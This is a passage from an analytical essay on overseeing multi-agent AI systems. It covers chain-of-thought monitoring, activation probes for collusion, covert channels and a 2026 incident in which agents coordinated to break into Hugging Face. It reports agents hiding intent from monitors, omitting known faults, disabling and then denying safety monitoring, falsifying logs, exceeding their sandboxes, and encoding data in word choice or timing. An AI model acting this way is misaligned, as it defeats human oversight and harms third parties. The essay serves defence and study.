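Information theory makes this loss precise. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Let S be the worker's intention, R its reasoning and M its report. If the intention can affect the report only through the reasoning, then

I(S;M) ≤ I(S;R)

The data-processing inequality implies that turning a worker's reasoning into a report M can preserve or lose information about the worker's intention S, but cannot add any. A monitor that reads only the report computes its score V from M, so similarly I(S;V) ≤ I(S;M), however capable the monitor is.

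Suppose half of the workers intend to hide a fault and their reasoning always reveals it. Then I(S;R) is 1 bit. If the workers hiding faults write the same reports as honest ones, I(S;M) is 0 and the monitor can only guess. If half of the workers hiding faults use a telltale phrase that honest workers never use, I(S;M) is about 0.31 bits. The best monitor then catches that half, and it can catch more only by flagging honest workers too.

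A report's content matters more than its length. Even a 50,000-token report would not have helped the monitor if it left out the gift cards, which the worker could have mentioned in one 20-token sentence. The monitor could also question the worker, which may bring out more, but the worker chooses what to include in that answer too.

The inequality holds only if R includes everything the model computed to produce the report. The written chain of thought is just one part of that computation, and researchers have spent much of the past two years measuring how informative that part is.

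### Summary, mistake or concealment

A worker could leave out the gift cards for quite different reasons and send the same report each time.

| Why the report omits the fault | What the chain of thought would contain | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Honest summary: the worker judged the fault too minor to mention | The fault and the reason for leaving it out | A required field for known problems |
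| Error: the worker wrongly believed that the code handled gift cards | The same false belief | A test with a gift-card order |
| Deliberate omission: the worker wanted its work to look finished | The fault and perhaps the motive, if the worker wrote them down | Reading the chain of thought |

The company depends on honest summaries from workers because they save the orchestrator from reading dozens of files. A required field for known problems would help against deliberate omission, since a worker hiding a problem would have to write "none", a false statement that an auditor can check later.

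Current models leave out things they know. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two incidents from October 2026. In one, a staff member told an agent not to send any messages about its task, and the agent took this, perhaps mistakenly, as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. In the other, an agent removed OpenAI's monitoring system while migrating a program and then told the user it had not disabled the system, so a monitor that read only the agent's report would have found a denial.

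### Sending the reasoning straight to the monitor

The obvious remedy is to show the monitor the workers' chains of thought. The payment company's gateway for model requests could copy each chain of thought to the monitor as the model produces it, without going through the orchestrator. With eight workers, the monitor would have to read up to 1.6 million tokens instead of 8,000, so the company would probably need to run cheap and expensive monitors in series.

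This remedy worked well at first. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models that cheated on coding tests often stated their plan outright, in words such as "Let's hack", and that a second model could flag the cheating by reading their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Its contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

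*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) restates the argument that models' written reasoning offers a fragile opportunity for monitoring. The opportunity exists because today's models reason in human language and, on sufficiently hard tasks, cannot succeed without writing out their steps. Developers could lose it by changing what they reward in training or by adopting latent reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps as internal numbers instead of words.

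The same paper proposes two inexpensive measures that another language model can score. Legibility is how well a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A worker's chain of thought could be fully legible and still have poor coverage, for example if the model detected the gift-card fault but did not write about it.

According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a developer that wanted to base a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) on this kind of monitoring would need readable text and would also have to find out what dangerous things the model can do without writing its reasoning. If a worker can plan a theft of card numbers without writing the plan down, an innocent chain of thought is poor evidence that it has no such plan.

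### Does the written reasoning show what drove the action?

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Portuguese-language news report, describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025. Researchers added hints to test questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often invented justifications for those answers.

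These percentages probably understate what a careful reader could learn. As Exame also reports, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Following a hint also takes little reasoning, so the hint test is weak evidence about long tasks where the model needs its written steps.

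Training can greatly change how often a model reports what influenced its answer. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, in settings that rewarded wrong answers if they matched a cue in the prompt. Afterwards, 88% of the model's responses exploited the cue without admitting it. When the researchers first trained the model to acknowledge such cues, the figure was only 6%, mainly because the model became more open about them. By the end, it mentioned their influence 94% of the time, compared with 10% without the extra training. The payment company rents its models, so it would have to rely on the vendor for this kind of training.

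#### Models that can control their reasoning

Monitoring a worker's chain of thought is less useful if the worker can control what it writes there. In March 2026, this seemed unlikely to be a problem. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a benchmark that gives models instructions about their chain of thought, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most of the models followed these instructions less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had already used the word and then used it four more times.

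By September the picture had changed. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives figures from OpenAI's tests on more than 13,000 tasks, for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Share of cases in which it controlled its reasoning as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Google's models could control their chain of thought earlier. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its chain of thought. Nobody knew this when the model came out, he adds, because the benchmark for measuring it did not exist yet.

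Following an instruction in a test is different from hiding a plan unprompted. But when OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote much less of it. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. According to OpenAI findings quoted by thezvi, the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading such monitors in some tests.

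Some evidence, however, favors monitoring a model's reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi interprets Google's results as showing that the model can often defeat a reasoning monitor when it has a motive, but that doing so worsens its performance on hard tasks. This fits the argument that hard tasks require written steps. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on outside software projects in 29.2% of runs, and often acknowledged the limits of its task in its reasoning before exceeding them. A monitor that read the reasoning in those runs would have had good evidence of this.

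#### When more text makes the monitor worse

A monitor can read the full reasoning and still misjudge it. Exame reports that in another of the institute's simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought.

OpenAI did not publish an explanation or the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A plausible cause is that the worker's account of its actions persuaded the monitor. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other experiments, the reasoning sometimes revealed problems that a monitor that saw only actions had missed.

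The payment company could have its monitor score the actions alone, score them again with the reasoning, and raise an alert if either score is high. On the institute's records, that rule would have missed at most 19% of violations, but it would also raise every false alarm that either score produces. Showing the monitor the actions and reasoning together from the start is simpler, but a plausible excuse in the reasoning could lead it to dismiss a violation it would have flagged from the actions alone.

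### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

Developers can damage a model's chain of thought without meaning to. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's open talk of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

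According to further details Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Features of the model's solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common during training. If shortcuts overall rose by the same percentage, silent ones became about four times as common. Anyone who tracked only suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common.

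In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on reasoning caused the silence, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The finding matches a 2025 result from OpenAI, which deliberately penalised "bad thoughts" and found that most of the misbehaviour continued while the model hid its intent. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Google follows a similar policy and avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal.

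The payment company could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale. If it fine-tuned its workers and used the monitor's alerts as a penalty, it would reward them for staying silent as well as for behaving well. Even without training, it might keep rewriting a worker's instructions until the alerts stopped. This puts far weaker pressure on the worker than training does, but the company would still need another check, such as a planted fault, to tell whether the worker's behaviour had improved or only its wording.

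### Workers whose reasoning never arrives

A worker may write an informative chain of thought that the payment company never receives, because the vendor decides what leaves its servers. A post on Google's developer forum, *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, complains that customers of Gemini 2.5 Pro could see only a summary of the model's reasoning. The interface returned the original as an encrypted "thought signature". The company's gateway can log everything the vendor returns, but here that would be only the summary and data that nobody at the company could read.

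OpenAI has pointed out that a model's unrestricted reasoning may contain text unfit for users, and has suggested that a separate model could summarise or clean it, without restricting the reasoning itself. But because the summary is made from the original reasoning, a customer monitoring the worker can learn no more about its intention from the summary than from the original, and may learn much less.

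OpenAI temporarily asked even the AI Security Institute, an official evaluator, to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models. According to Exame, the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

The payment company has even less information when it settles a disputed refund with the bank's agent over A2A, which lets that agent keep its reasoning private. The bank could run its own monitor on that reasoning and send the company only a suspicion score. The score would reveal little about the bank's business, but the company could not verify it, and the bank might not want to report its own agent.

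### Reading activations instead of text

The activation probes described earlier examine another part of R, the numbers inside the model. To build a linear probe, researchers record these activations from agents they know to be honest and from agents they know to be colluding, each record being a list of several thousand numbers. They then fit a set of weights, d, that best separates the two groups. For a new agent with activations a, the score is

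s = a · d

which means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. A high score means that the agent's internal state resembles that of the known colluders.

In April 2026, Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, extended this method from single agents to groups. Their benchmark, NARCBench, puts four agents in a shared conversation. In half of the runs, two of them first agree on a hidden goal in a private channel. The benchmark has three tiers:

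| Tier | Task | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Core | A committee votes on a choice, in 50 scenarios from 17 fields, and the colluders steer the vote | 100 |
| Transfer | Six other kinds of work, including code review, stock analysis and news writing | 72 |
| Stego | Blackjack, where one player signals the card count to another in ordinary table talk | 40 |

Rose and colleagues trained their probe only on Core and applied it unchanged to the other tiers. They compared five ways to turn four agents' activations into one score for the group. The results are AUROC values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

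| Technique | What it measures | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score of any agent | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Asymmetry Probe | The average and spread of the four scores, combined by a classifier | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Sorted Concatenation | All four agents' activations, in order of score, read by a classifier | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
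| Activation Alignment | How similar the agents' activations are to one another | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The techniques' average scores across the seven kinds of task outside Core ranged from 0.60 to 0.86. The perfect scores on Core are less impressive than they look because every scenario was a committee vote, even though the researchers tested each field with a probe trained on the other sixteen.

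No technique was best on every task. The Asymmetry Probe had the highest average, but on sabotage of code reviews, which is close to the payment company's work, it scored 0.66 and Sorted Concatenation scored 0.86. On news writing, the Asymmetry Probe scored 0.88 and Sorted Concatenation scored 0.43. A company would not know in advance which form collusion would take, so it would have to run several techniques.

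The probe showed its clearest advantage over reading text in the blackjack games. A language model that read the table talk flagged honest and colluding games about equally often, because the signals looked like normal conversation. Over 39 hands, the probe's average score while players read the same message from the signaller was +0.29 for the partner who knew the code and −1.41 for the honest players.

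An AUROC of 0.84 is still far too low for a busy hub. If the scores of honest and colluding groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of honest groups would catch only about 18% of colluding ones. The probe would be more useful for choosing which sessions a stronger monitor should read than for deciding when to stop work.

Repeated checks also produce more false alarms, as in the 200-message sessions described earlier. A later version of the paper proposes limiting them with a running score. The score starts at 1, and each check multiplies it by a value that averages at most 1 when the agents are honest. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. An honest group then has at most a 1% chance of triggering an alarm, however long the session lasts. This guarantee depends on correct calibration, which is hard if the agents' work differs from the data used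 to develop the probe.

The experiments also do not show how well the probes would work against a capable opponent. All the agents ran on one open model, Qwen3-32B, and colluded because their prompts told them to. Even so, they failed to coordinate in four of the 50 Core scenarios. The researchers varied the prompts so that the probe would not merely detect their wording, but could not completely rule out that it did. They did not test agents that knew about the probe and tried to suppress the signal.

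Recording activations requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, so the payment company could build its own probes only for open models it ran on its own machines. It would need a separate probe for each model, because the same direction doesn't have the same meaning in two models. For a rented model, the vendor could run the probe and send the hub one score per worker. Peak Suspicion, Deception Split and the Asymmetry Probe need only these scores to judge the group.

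## Communication that bypasses the hub or is hidden in its messages

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on confidential data without letting it pass the data on. Blocking the program's messages is not enough, because it can still signal to another program through any shared resource that it can affect and the other can observe. One of Lampson's examples was a file that two programs cannot open at the same time. The sender opens the file or leaves it closed, the receiver tries to open it, and each attempt transmits a yes or a no.

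The payment company's workers share many such resources. A side channel is any way for agents to pass information other than through the open content of permitted messages. How much of the channel is visible to the hub's monitor depends on what carries the signal.

| What carries the signal | Example | What the monitor at the hub receives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | The database worker leaves a note in a file that the accounting worker later opens | Nothing |
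| Timing | A worker sends its report either at once or after a minute's delay | An ordinary report and the time it arrived |
| Hidden meaning in permitted text | By agreement, "all tests pass" means one thing and "every test passes" another | The full text, which looks harmless |

Shared storage is the most useful of these to agents because it can carry whole files, and an agent can read a note left there without having agreed on a code beforehand. Complete mediation would require checking every read and write as well as every message, but a hub checks only the messages.

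The hub can also become a timing channel. Lampson pointed out that a program can signal by changing how busy a computer is. In the earlier queueing example, a rise in traffic from 5 to 9 messages a second lengthened the average delay from 0.2 seconds to 1 second. One worker could therefore signal by sending either a burst of harmless messages or none, and another could read the signal by timing how long the hub takes to reply to it.

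### How much a choice of words can carry

If a worker can write a message in k acceptable ways and the recipient knows what each wording stands for, the choice of wording carries at most log₂ k bits. With eight wordings that is 3 bits per message, so a thousand messages can carry 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes. That is only a short paragraph of text, but a 16-digit card number needs only about 53 bits, so 18 messages are enough for one number and a thousand could carry 55.

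The bound applies to the message as a whole, so longer messages can hide more. If a report has ten sentences and the worker can write each in eight ways, there are 8¹⁰ possible reports and the choice among them can carry 30 bits.

A sender that wants to avoid notice has to accept a lower rate. Suppose honest workers use the first of two wordings 90% of the time. A worker that used both equally often would stand out after a few dozen messages. If it keeps to the usual proportions, each message carries on average

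−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

instead of 1. The two workers also need to agree on the code. In the blackjack experiment by Rose and colleagues, the players did this in a private channel before the game, and a monitor that saw that channel would have had an easy job. Copies of one model might settle on the same code without discussing it, which would be much harder to catch.

In 1985 the US Department of Defense published guidance on such channels in its standard for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The guidance classed rates above 100 bits per second as high and rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It also recommended that systems be able to audit, wherever possible, the use of channels faster than 0.1 bits per second. A payment worker that hides 3 bits in a message every 20 seconds sends 0.15 bits per second, which is within the acceptable range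 but fast enough to fall under the audit recommendation. At that rate, it can leak a card number in six minutes. The limits make sense against someone trying to smuggle out a large archive, but they offer little protection for secrets as short as card numbers and passwords.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the best-documented real case, the agents communicated without a hidden code. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given security flaw in a piece of software. Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to work alone. But all of them could fetch software from Artifactory, an internal package repository, and they discovered that they could also store text there.

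Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and a copy of the messages. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the repository, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

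An agent started the main message board after spending seven hours on its task and correctly concluding that the task was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same repository and left a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had a similar reason to join. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

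The agents soon found a way to work out the answers without exploiting the flaws. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that a grader would search their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records there showing how the grading worked. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI did not use a grader to search the transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

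#### An orchestrator nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer started to organise the others. It gave out roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. Some agents recruited for the coordinator by persuading agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results but might help the rest.

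The agents also developed rules for claiming a job, putting it on hold or vetoing it. Anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this. Coordination still often broke down. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

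On July 10, an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. The next day, another discovery gave the agents a way into the company's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this phase joined the attack, now mostly under different coordinators. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but wanted to help their peers. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Activity fell early on July 12, when many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

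Both investigations found that agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of these entries were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

#### Warnings that did not stop it

OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicating this way weeks earlier.

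| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training start to leave notes for one another in the repository |
| May 26 | An OpenAI team observes an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to agents using the board, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Agent traffic brings the repository down; OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of it and replaces it, which erases the messages |
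| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents create new boards in the replacement |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stolen credentials, which Hugging Face recognises |

The board came back about a day after the evaluations resumed. OpenAI had closed the route agents had used to take control of the repository, but agents could still leave messages in it. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the board was for. Most of the agents also ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed, so replacing the repository removed the messages but not what the model had learned. More speculatively, Anderson worries that repeated clearing will favour the groups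 of agents that are most persistent and best hidden.

Activity inside OpenAI triggered the alert that led to the discovery, days after the attack had ended. By then, agents had reached credentials in OpenAI's cloud systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool. Agents that use a side channel for long enough may therefore also get access to the monitor.

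#### Why the agents looked for each other

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training its models to start other agents and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool. In old training records, it found rare cases in which agents improvised a channel even though the tool was switched off. Often one agent found notes that another had saved for its own use and inferred that other agents were present. Cooperation helped with the tasks, so training rewarded it. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases such as sharing data rose sharply.

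This explanation is plausible, but it comes from searching old records after the outcome was known. A stronger test would compare the model with one trained in the same way without the collaboration tool. If the explanation is right, it complicates monitoring agents through an orchestrator, because training a model to work well under an orchestrator may also make it more likely to look for other agents when no orchestrator is present.

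#### Remedies

OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate agrees with the replay described earlier and is credible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But it covers only the alert, not how staff would respond to it. On June 27, people who received an alert correctly identified the message board and still let the run continue. The later rule that staff must pause a run when in doubt addresses this failure more directly than a better monitor would. OpenAI is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and on formal escalation triggers, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

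OpenAI also removed Artifactory from the research environment for its sandboxes, shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It now requires stronger sandboxes for high-risk code and is placing sensors on the machines that host them. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company removed other potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced accounts' permanent access. OpenAI plans to train agents to be more resistant to messages from unverified channels.

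#### What a hub would have changed

No hub existed, because the agents were not supposed to communicate at all. If OpenAI had added an orchestrator and a monitor that read the orchestrator's messages, the monitor would have seen assignments and reports but not the message board. An agent with an impossible task could have asked the orchestrator for help, which might have removed some of the motive for using the board, but it might equally have asked in both places.

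The measures needed to enforce a hub would have helped more than the hub itself. If each agent had had separate credentials, no shared place to write, and connections only to a router and its own tools, the monitor alone would have received the first request for ideas. But the agents later found previously unknown flaws in the repository software, so even that arrangement would have depended on the quality of the software enforcing it.

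The board was also nearly a hub. OpenAI estimates that a single area of the repository held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents passed through Artifactory, and the investigators could reconstruct the collaboration largely because so much of it was in one place. A monitor reading new entries there on July 8 would, within hours, have found agents asking one another how to cheat. The payment company should therefore treat any store that several workers can write to as a message channel and have a monitor read it. The monitor would still miss some traffic, because the OpenAI agents also exchanged files through outside services, although Wijk and colleagues think this was a small minority of the total.

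### Notes left in public places

Agents that can reach the internet can communicate without sharing a company's systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered this on July 28, 2026, while testing seven models on simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and files it had created, which later agents found and used.

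In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

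The messages on GitHub show that agents can cooperate without running at the same time. If the payment company's accounting worker leaves a note on a public site on Monday, another worker can find it on Thursday, after the first has finished and the hub has closed its session. AISI noticed the agents only because its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself and has since begun adding one that can block actions as they happen.

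Removing agents' write access may not be enough either. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers believe the agents had a timed research task with read-only internet access and found a way around the restriction. In the posts, the agents asked for answers and pooled results. The researchers consider this a separate case from the Hugging Face attack, though they could see only the posts, not the agents' reasoning.

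The wiki's history also resembles the repository's. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, a moderator cleaned up the first posts on June 2, but the agents returned two weeks later and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers later found more sites. A company cannot expect to watch every place where agents could leave a note, but it has a better chance of controlling which sites its workers can reach.

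### Messages that arrive but cannot be read

A message that passes through the hub in full may still give the monitor little information, because agents that work together for a long time develop shorthand. On the OpenAI agents' board, agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer obtained by cheating, because they expected the grader to disqualify it. They called the grader "causal" if it checked how an agent had got its answer. Neither usage is secret, but a monitor that read one such message without the earlier ones would probably misunderstand it. Even Wijk and colleagues, who had the transcripts, could only say what they believed the agents meant by "oracle".

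The investigators also found that individual messages were hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. Most of the files on the board were compressed archives, which a monitor would have to unpack before reading. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to get through the material in six days. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The same model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. The payment company's monitor would have to read this way continuously, with far less money and a few seconds per message.

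Training may make the shorthand denser. Anderson points out that when developers train agents to work in teams with limits on tokens and turns, the agents gain from packing more into each message, which may make the messages harder for people to follow. This can happen without anyone intending it. Reid and colleagues expect communication in some multi-agent systems to drift beyond what people can read. They list this failure separately from steganography, in which agents deliberately hide one message inside another. The company could watch for drift by regularly giving its monitor a sample of messages and asking it to predict what the recipient will do next. If the predictions get worse while the workers continue to cooperate well, the messages probably contain information that the monitor cannot interpret.

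Agents could also communicate without text. Inside a model, each token becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and the model turns its results back into words only at the end. In some experimental systems, one agent passes these vectors directly to another. This avoids the work of writing and reading text, and it preserves details that words would lose.

A monitor may have far more information to check when agents exchange vectors instead of text. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many. Much of that space may be unused, but nobody can tell by reading the vector. Another model could translate it into text, but the monitor would have to trust the translation. An activation probe could score the vector, but only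 for the kinds of harm that the probe's developers had examples of.

The payment company is unlikely to adopt this by accident, because its vendors' models return text. A company that runs open models on its own machines could adopt it, and would be tempted to if it made its agents faster and cheaper. Every message would then still pass through the hub, but no auditor could read the log.

### Closing the channels

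Removing shared places where agents can write is the most effective defence, since they carried nearly all the traffic in the known cases, but it is also expensive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, and examined each type of work separately before restoring it. It says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

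The payment company cannot remove everything its workers share, because they are all changing the same codebase. The worker that writes tests has to read the others' code, and any of them could leave a note in a comment. If each worker had a separate sandbox, the company could at least send every code change through the router as a message, so that a monitor reads it on the way. A meaning hidden in the choice of variable names would still get through.

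Fixed message formats reduce the number of ways to write a report. A form with one field for three possible statuses and another for whether the tests passed allows six combinations, or 2.6 bits. A worker that uses these fields for signalling has to make false statements that an auditor can check. But if the form also lists ten changed files, the order of the list can carry almost 22 bits (log₂ 10!). The router can remove that channel by sorting the list alphabetically. It can also make timing less informative by delivering reports only at fixed intervals, though this delays them.

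A fixed form has no field for anything its designer did not foresee, so the worker that noticed the fault with gift cards could have reported it only in free text. The required field for known problems suggested earlier would help, but a dishonest worker could also hide a signal in it.

The company could keep the free text and have a separate model reword it before delivery. If a worker signals by choosing between two phrases, the rewording scrambles the signal. Suppose it flips the hidden bit with probability e. The capacity that remains is

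1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits per message. At e = 0.5 nothing survives. At e = 0.25 about 0.19 bits do, so that a card number needs at least 280 messages instead of 53. This slows a leak without ending it, and it does not affect signals in the content. A worker can still choose which of several true facts to mention, or which harmless file to change first, and a faithful rewording preserves these choices.

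Rewording can also damage the work. Code, file names and error messages must stay exactly as they are, so the rewriting model has to leave unchanged some text in which a worker could hide something. Rounding an exchange rate of 0.9237 to 0.92 would repeat the mistake that made the refunds a few cents short. The log needs to keep both the original and the reworded message so that an auditor can tell whether the worker or the rewriting model introduced an error.

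Developers could also train agents not to use side channels by penalising them when a monitor detects one. Anderson warns that as long as hidden cooperation helps agents earn rewards, this penalty also teaches them to hide it better. In 2025, OpenAI's penalty on "bad thoughts" similarly taught a model to hide its intent.

Each defence makes the team slower or less capable, so the company has reason to apply them unevenly. The worker that writes the customer's refund page has no secrets to pass on and can report in free text. The accounting worker can read stored card numbers, and the bank-connection worker can send data outside the company, so it would be worth the inconvenience to limit communication between those two to a sorted form, with no free text and no shared files. When the form cannot express a problem, the accounting worker can raise it with a person.

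## What tools do that messages do not show

Suppose the payment company's test worker makes one tool call, "run the test suite", and reports that all 212 tests pass. The report is true. But the command may have started dozens of programs, and none of them writes to the orchestrator. Any of the following could have happened:

- **Changed files.** A test overwrote its file of expected refunds with the wrong new amounts, so it will pass from now on.
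- **A downloaded package.** The tests needed an extra library, whose installation script ran with the worker's permissions.
- **A network request.** A settings file contained the bank's live address instead of its test address, so one test paid a real refund.
- **A process left running.** A small web server that the tests started is still running and accepts connections.

### Five levels of record

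| Level | Record of the test run | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's report | "All 212 tests pass" | Anything the worker did not notice or left out |
| Tool call and result | The command, the printed output and a code for success | Whatever the programs did without printing it |
| Operating-system events | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The reason for each event, and its effects on other machines |
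| Network traffic | Connections to the package site and the bank, with times and amounts of data | Changes on the worker's own machine, and usually the content, which is encrypted |
| Final state | The changed file, the new package and the running server, found by comparing the system before and after | Which agent made each change, and anything that left no change, such as reading a password |

A success code is weak evidence of what a tool did. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that a web service can return a success code with a wrong answer. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that checks citations with a script someone has tampered with. The agent's log contains one command that finished normally, but the operating-system events show a program opening the user's private key and then connecting to an outside server.

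To record the final state, *Agent System Operations* (2026) suggests saving regular checkpoints, and notes that a coding agent's repository already provides them as stored revisions. The payment company's repository would show the changed test file, but not the running server or the refund. To find the refund, the company would have to check the bank's records.

System records can also have large gaps. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compared recording tools and found that one, CamFlow, lost roughly 95% of its network log and 96% of its file log. CamFlow still produced the largest network graph of any tool tested, so an auditor can't tell from a record's size whether it is complete.

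### Joining purpose to effect

Messages show purpose without effects. The hub's log contains the orchestrator's request for tests of euro refunds, but no sign that one of the tests reached the live bank. System records show effects without purpose. They contain the connection to the bank, which would be correct if the engineer had asked for a live test and a costly mistake otherwise. An auditor therefore has to match the two records, using several kinds of evidence:

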